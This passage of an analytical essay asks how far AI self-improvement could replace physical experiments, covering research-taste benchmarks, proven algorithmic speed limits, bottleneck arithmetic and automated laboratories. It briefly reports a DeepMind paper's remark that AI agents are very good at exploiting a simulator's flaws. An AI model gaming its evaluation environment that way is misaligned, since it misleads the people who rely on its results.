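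An AI doesn't need to predict everything its successor will do. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger player would be equally strong, but a weak player can still predict who will win. Such predictions usually rest on trends, which can mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how, in early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's measure of AI capabilities and predicted that growth would slow. The next model did better than they had predicted.

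### How well AI chooses experiments

AI systems can already choose some software experiments better than experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, and the same second AI wrote the code in every session. Each session allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

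Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. A model that efficient would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert all 40. Because there were only eight problems, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An average session cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has been doubling only every 14.6 months.

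The problems favoured AI in some ways. Each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. However, the experts had worked with the score, and four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The models rarely repeated a run to check for noise, whereas the best experts measured the noise first. None of 540 AI submissions contained a component new to the literature.

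TasteVal doesn't test whether AI can choose problems worth studying, and AI seems weaker at that. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions. The choice of question is also hard to score, because experts disagree about it. Anthropic collected experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time.

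To help assess whether an AI could skip experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. They measured each error relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect predictor would have an average error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models' average error was about halfway between the two. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

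A model that closed the whole gap would have little reason to run such an experiment, because its prediction would be more accurate than the result of a single noisy run. But when the models in this test made their predictions, they could see the scores of at least two earlier experiments from the same session. The test therefore supports the weak claim, that a system could run far fewer experiments, more than the strong claim, that it could run none. More thinking has not yet clearly replaced experiments. When Opus 5.0 had to think much longer while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range included zero.

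Choosing experiments well can prevent wasted ones, but producing a trained model always takes some computing. Suppose the best expert needs 40 hours, and the shortest training run that can produce an equally good model takes one hour. A researcher who chose that run on the first attempt would be 40 times as efficient, which is the most that better choices could achieve. At the current pace of doubling, AI would reach that limit in about a year. After that, it could get faster only by finding a quicker way to train the model.

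## Whether self-improvement would close the gap

The sixth premise is that self-improvement would make up for the simulator's gaps sooner than ordinary testing would. A self-improving system could gain computing power, find better algorithms, learn more from existing data or speed up experiments, but each of these has a limit. New chips need factories, some problems require a proven minimum amount of computation whatever the algorithm, existing data omit many facts, and experiments have to wait for metals, cells and patients to change. Even an AI that chose its experiments perfectly would still have to run them, and outside software each one may take months.

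### More computing power

The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes about seven years. A self-improving AI could get part of that increase sooner. If simulations now use 1% of the chips, giving them half would immediately increase their share 50-fold. After that, the AI would need better chip designs and more factories, and factories usually take at least two years to build. The physical limits on computing are much further away.

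A thousandfold increase is worth a lot for some calculations and very little for others:

| Calculation | How the work grows | What 1,000 times more computing allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DFT | N³ | 10 times as many electrons |
| Direct simulation of turbulence | Re³ | 10 times the Reynolds number |
| Coupled cluster | N⁷ | a molecule 2.7 times as large |
| Full table of a wave function on a 1,000-point grid | 1,000ᴺ | one more electron |

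None of it reveals the pores in a particular casting, or tells the AI that it should have included sand.

### Faster algorithms and their proved limits

A better algorithm gets the same answer with less computation. In late 2026, AI systems found faster algorithms for two basic tasks in simulation, then proved how much faster still any algorithm for those tasks could be.

The first task is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The product of two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns has n² entries, and the school method needs *n* multiplications for each, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones, and using his method at each level reduces the total to about n^2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the school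 method takes 1,073,741,824 multiplications and Strassen's takes 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

By 2026, half a century of further work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October an OpenAI model proved that it could be as low as 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not provide an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs one whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as desired. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound for every number system in which division works.

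Pass's method starts with polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Suppose a program must multiply one polynomial *A* by *c* + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. It multiplies *A* by the *c* differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁ instead, shifts the results and adds them up. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎.

If *c* is large enough, the two terms don't overlap. The program reads off AP₁ and uses it to recover the other products one at a time. The gap between the two terms has room for part of another product, so *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 results. Each multiplication is slightly longer than before, but repeating the trick in many variables turns the small gain into a lower exponent. With *c* = 10 the exponent can approach 2.37, about the old record, and with *c* = 100 it can approach 2.26.

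On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the argument, which concerns a different task, checking lists for repeated items. If anyone could multiply matrices with a lower exponent, they could merge many list-checking circuits into one smaller than the minimum size for that task. OpenAI's paper also derives a minimum for each size of matrix, half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 1,024 rows, that is about 3 million, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses.

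The second task is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Programs use it to simulate turbulence on regular grids and to add up electrical forces between distant atoms. Since the 1960s the standard method has taken about *n* log *n* steps for *n* points. OpenAI's second November paper lowers this to about *n*√(log *n*) and proves that no circuit built from weighted additions can do better.

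### What the new algorithms change in practice

For now, the new matrix methods make no simulation faster. An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger, but does not include the constant factor. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. If the constant were only a million, the method would take 1,000,000 × n^2.25 multiplications. It would overtake Strassen's method at nearly 60 billion rows, and a matrix that size would need several million times the memory of El Capitan. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which surveys the October papers, likewise found that OpenAI's argument gives no competitive method for any finite size of matrix.

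Strassen's idea works on real computers, but programmers apply it only a few times in succession, because the extra additions and data movement soon take more time than the method saves. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) tested one to three successive applications, or levels, on a laptop processor, and reports that other researchers have used such methods effectively on graphics chips. Three levels remove about a third of the multiplications, since (7/8)³ ≈ 0.67. If matrix multiplication takes 40% of a simulation's running time, three levels would make the whole simulation at most 15% faster.

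Engineers often avoid full matrices. In the heat calculation for the turbine blade, each of the 1.6 million cells exchanges heat only with its neighbours, so nearly every entry in the matrix is zero. Applying that matrix once takes about 11 million multiplications, while multiplying two full matrices of the same size would take at least 5×10¹³ multiplications by the new minimum. The proof covers exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, so it does not rule out an AI finding a faster method for matrices that have a pattern.

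The saving on Fourier transforms is limited too. A grid of a trillion points has a logarithm (to base 2) of about 40, and the square root of 40 is 6.3. If the constants were equal, the best possible method would be about six times faster than today's. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) refines an earlier algorithm that takes n(log n)^0.997 steps, a saving of about 1% on the same grid. Neither count includes moving data between processors, which takes much of the time on a supercomputer.

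These proofs show that some calculations will need substantial computing however much an AI improves itself. Before November, it was still possible that an AI would find a way to multiply matrices in about n² steps. For a matrix with a million rows, an exponent of 2.25 instead of 2 means 32 times as many steps. But computer scientists have proved such limits for few tasks, and some limits they only assumed have turned out to be wrong. In October an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as reported in Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a famous logic puzzle, takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. The new algorithm takes fewer, though still more than any power of the puzzle's size. The argument that no fast formula for DFT's universal functional exists also depends on an unproved assumption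 about hard problems, so it is weaker than the matrix result.

The largest practical gains will probably come from understanding particular systems. Zhai and colleagues' result for the FeMo-co cluster came from this kind of insight, not from a better exponent for matrix multiplication. An AI could make many such discoveries, but nobody can calculate in advance how many or how soon.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

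Even a perfect algorithm speeds up only the part of a project that consists of computing. Suppose physical tests take 30% of the time and thinking takes the rest. With infinitely fast thinking, the whole project goes

1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3

times faster. If simulation also removes nine tenths of the testing time, 3% of the original time remains, and the ceiling rises to 33. With thinking 100 times faster instead of infinitely fast, the speed-up is 27. If running the simulations takes another 2% of the original time, even infinitely fast thinking gives only 20.

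Replacing nine tenths of a project's tests can save much less than nine tenths of its testing time. Suppose a project has ten tests, of which nine each take 1% of the project's time and the last takes 21%. If an AI replaces the nine short tests, the project can go at most 4.8 times faster, even if all the other work becomes instant. This is a realistic worry in medicine, where the quick early tests of a drug are the easiest to simulate and the final trial in patients takes years.

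The time needed to build the simulator also matters. If an AI takes four years to build one that replaces a four-month engine test, the simulator saves time overall only after it has been used on 12 designs that engineers would otherwise have tested one after another.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

The calculation above treats the amount of testing as fixed unless something removes it. Economists have a more flexible tool, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which describes how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *X* the amount of experimenting, both equal to 1 today, and let *a* be the weight on thinking. The pace of progress is then

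Y = [aTᵖ + (1 − a)Xᵖ]^(1/p).

The substitution parameter *p* (usually written ρ) measures how easily thinking replaces experiments. At *p* = 1, an extra unit of either does equally well if the weights are equal. At *p* = 0 the function becomes T^a X^(1−a), so with equal weights each tenfold increase in thinking makes progress about three times faster, without end. If *p* is negative, progress has a ceiling, however much thinking the AI does:

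maximum Y = (1 − a)^(1/p).

At *p* = −1 this is the bottleneck formula again. The ceiling is extremely sensitive to *p*:

| p | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling if experiments have a weight of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 20 |
| −0.2 | 32 | about 410 |
| 0 | none | none |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the function to AI research, where the experiments are computer runs. Economists' estimates of *p* for labour and equipment range from about −1.2 to −0.15, with one for American manufacturing at −0.4. The post argues that the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because economists studied roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, not millionfold ones. They also measured the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In the long run, firms can also reorganize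 their work to use whatever is plentiful.

These are good reasons to distrust the low ceilings, but they don't show that the ceiling is high. A commenter on the post pointed out that the function gives absurd results if the starting point is wrong. For a company with modern researchers and one man with an abacus, *p* = −0.4 would mean that all the world's chips could make research only a few times faster. The answer therefore depends on whether thinking or experiments are scarcer today, which nobody has measured well.

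Another of the post's arguments does not apply to physical work. When AI algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many software experiments on the same chips, so self-improvement increases both inputs at once. But a better algorithm does not make a test engine run faster. For physical technologies, *p* depends largely on the first five premises. If a simulator meets them, thinking and computing can replace tests and *p* is close to 0 or above it; otherwise, *p* may be well below the economists' estimates.

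### Six ways to need fewer tests

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which a fast thinker could get by with less experimenting. It could:

1. find the answer in old observations;
2. invent a quicker test that is just as reliable;
3. run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel;
4. test many things at once and untangle the results;
5. build a device that runs the experiments faster;
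6. prepare for each of its top ten guesses and skip the test.

Their main example of the first is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that it was not tested on new data for eight years, until photographs taken during the eclipse of May 1919 showed starlight bending around the Sun. They think the delay held nothing up, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's law did not. They say scientists insist on new observations mainly because people fool themselves and sometimes cheat, and that a careful reasoner would not need that safeguard.

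The history supports them only in part. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein had not finished the theory, and he published a figure for the bending that was half the correct one. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, without any observation of the bending. That is an impressive case of reasoning in place of a test, but anyone who had trusted the 1911 calculation enough to skip the test would have been wrong by a factor of two.

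Mercury's orbit did not settle the matter on its own either. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury. Similar reasoning about Uranus had led him to predict Neptune, but it took a telescope to show in 1846 that Neptune was there. The two puzzles in old data were similar but had different answers. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's drift was better because it gave the right size for the drift without any adjustable numbers. A capable AI could recognize that advantage, but few problems in engineering or medicine have such a simple answer. The toxicity of a new drug, for example, may depend on dozens of unrelated facts about the body.

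Scientists sometimes accept a theory long before one of its key predictions is confirmed. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen* gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. Critics replied that the stars should then seem to shift during the year, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Astronomers had accepted the idea long before that, mainly because it fitted everything else they knew. But they were explaining how the planets already move, while an inventor has to predict what a new object will do.

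Quicker tests can save a great deal of time. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new blade alloy will survive 10,000 hours under load at 1,000 degrees. Instead of waiting 14 months, they can heat it further and use a standard rule of thumb:

absolute temperature × (20 + log₁₀ of the hours to failure) = constant.

At 1,100 degrees, the equivalent test takes about 180 hours, or a little over a week. The rule holds only if the metal fails in the same way at both temperatures. The tiny particles that strengthen many blade alloys can dissolve if the metal gets too hot, and the short test would then be of little use for predicting how the real blade behaves.

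Averaging many unreliable tests can give a reliable result if their errors are independent. If each quick measurement of the blade's temperature is off by about 80 degrees at random, the average of 16 is off by about 20. But if the method also reads 30 degrees too low every time, averaging won't remove that error.

Testing many things at once can work even better. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 drugs kills a bacterium. A laboratory can give each drug a different ten-digit binary number, then make ten mixtures, the first containing every drug whose first digit is 1, the second every drug whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right drug's number are 1, so ten simultaneous tests can replace 1,000 separate ones. The scheme needs changes if several drugs work, and it fails if the drugs interfere with one another, which is likely in a mixture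 of 500. More thinking can help interpret moderately messy results, but it can't recover an effect that never appeared in them.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of a device that speeds up experiments: a bacterium that makes all the drugs an AI would test, and perhaps another that takes instructions by radio. Nobody has built either, so an AI would first need experiments to develop them. The Human Genome Project is a better example. Planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using improved methods. But they still had to read the sequence from DNA, because they could not have worked it out by thought alone.

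The last method is to prepare for every likely outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares cite GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. Engineers launched a test satellite in 1977 with the relativistic correction switched off. Its clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, against a predicted 446.5, and they switched the correction on. The design worked because there were only two likely outcomes and the engineers could choose the right setting after launch. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and often no single design suits them all. The engineers also still needed an experiment, which they ran in orbit.

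Space probes, another of their examples, also involve more testing than the argument suggests. Engineers think hard before a launch because they can't easily repair a probe afterwards, but they also shake it, freeze it and run it in vacuum chambers for months. The builders of the James Webb Space Telescope tested it more on the ground because a failed launch would have been so expensive, and in 2018 a noise test shook loose some of the fasteners on its sunshield cover.

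### Data that don't exist yet

All six methods need some data, and critics think gathering it will be the slow step. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programmers have left a vast record of their actual work, but for most other jobs there are only descriptions and advice. Better learning methods cannot help where no data exist. Reed argues that simulated practice cannot fill the gap either, because an AI cannot score its own attempts at a task it doesn't yet understand. As evidence, Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written code changes that pass a well-known coding benchmark's automatic grader.

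Reed adds that some facts don't exist until people act. Millions of customers show what a product is worth by buying it or not, and no simulator has access to those choices before they are made. He concludes that AI will reach superhuman ability in most fields only by working in them, slowly and in public.

Reed's argument is persuasive for shops, elections and wars, but much less so for a turbine blade. The blade's performance depends on hot gas rather than people's preferences, and engineers know the equations that govern the gas. A simulator based on those equations can score an attempt that nobody has made, at least within the range that tests have covered. For physical technology, the argument is strongest when a new device falls outside that range or depends on how people use it.

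Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts Reed's view with that of Tom Davidson of Forethought, which expects AI to discover far more efficient ways of learning. Davidson argues that such ways must exist because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's cars needed. Reed replies that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step, the AI would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would probably fail.

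The teenager shows that a good learner needs fewer examples, but each example still takes as long to arrive. Both sides accept that experiments that must be done in sequence will still take time. An AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing in people. It could look for an early sign in the blood instead, but somebody would have to show that the sign predicts a longer life.

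*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view. It predicts that AI will produce new hypotheses with almost no effort, so that the backlog moves to laboratory testing. Old records can help narrow down which hypotheses to test, but they often show only that two things occur together. If patients on a certain drug die more often, for example, a controlled trial can show whether the drug is harmful or doctors are giving it to the sickest people.

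Reading a human genome has become thousands of times cheaper, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubled every nine years for decades. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion per drug. AI could even make trials harder to fill by designing treatments for small groups of patients, which leaves fewer people to test them on. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter ideas but not treating them as equal to experiments, partly because AI agents are very good at exploiting a simulator's flaws.

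### Loops that include experiments

A self-improving system can use both simulation and real tests. It can propose a change, try it on real equipment and use the result to choose the next one. Suppose an AI is choosing between two ways for a robot arm to pick up a cup. Recorded data favour the first, but on a laboratory bench it succeeds in 2 of 20 trials, while the second succeeds in 16. With so few trials, the second method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but the difference between the methods is too large to be chance. The 40 trials are enough to stop the AI from choosing the worse method, which it would have done if it had relied on the recorded data.

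Such loops are much slower than loops in software. Luo and colleagues point out that every candidate takes robot time, a person or machine has to reset the scene, and grippers wear out as the robot practises. Restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair objects the robot has broken. Extra data that robots collect on their own often bring modest gains that level off, and can make performance worse. The surveyed robots learn better behaviour, and some systems also improve the training procedure. But none of the physical studies has isolated a gain from recursion, in which the part that makes improvements gets better and then uses that gain to improve itself again.

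Automated laboratories apply the same kind of loop to chemistry and biology. King traces them to Eve, the successor to the robot scientist Adam. Eve screened possible drugs and used the results of each round to decide what to test in the next. A laboratory that runs day and night works about four times as many hours as one with a 40-hour week. If tests take 30% of a project's time and all of them finish four times faster, the maximum overall speedup with infinitely fast thinking rises from 3.3 times to about 13. But much of the testing time may be spent waiting for cells to grow, which they already do overnight.

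AI companies have started to connect their models to laboratories of this kind. In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026, GPT-5 designed experiments in making protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots ran them. Over several rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. The work covered a single test protein, and people still had to prepare and load materials. The project supports the idea that AI can make experiments more productive, since few human teams would design 36,000 mixtures, but the model reached its result through a large number of real experiments.

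Speed can also multiply mistakes. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Computations, some from Google DeepMind, had predicted that the materials would be stable. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Many of the predicted materials had different metals arranged in a regular pattern, but in the samples the metals were probably mixed at random, as in known compounds. The automatic analysis missed the difference. An AI that learned from those results would have rated a faulty simulator as more reliable.

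### Estimating one technology at a time

How much time all this could save depends on the technology, and Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that almost nobody has worked out the saving for a specific technology. It quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilization of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI agrees that AI research could plausibly speed up greatly once AI does it. But her argument also assumes that a shortage of capable workers is the main thing holding such technologies back, which nobody has shown.

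Forecasts of economic growth do not settle the question, because an economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone building a starship. The one public exception Epoch AI could think of is a study by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI also answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, arguing that if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, smarter ones could too.

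A rough estimate for the turbine blade shows why such work would help. Suppose a new blade in a new alloy takes five years. Design and analysis take 42 months, a test of the alloy under load takes 14 months and the engine test takes four. If an AI did the design and analysis instantly, the project would still take 18 months. If the AI could also replace the 14-month test with the one-week test at 1,100 degrees, the project would take a little over four months, or about a fourteenth of the original time. If a simulator could replace the engine test as well, only the one-week test and the casting of samples would remain.

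The largest step in that estimate depends on whether the alloy fails the same way at 1,100 degrees as at 1,000. If laboratories have already tested similar alloys for long enough, an AI can find out from the records. Otherwise somebody has to run at least one 14-month test, and even a more intelligent AI would have to wait for the result.
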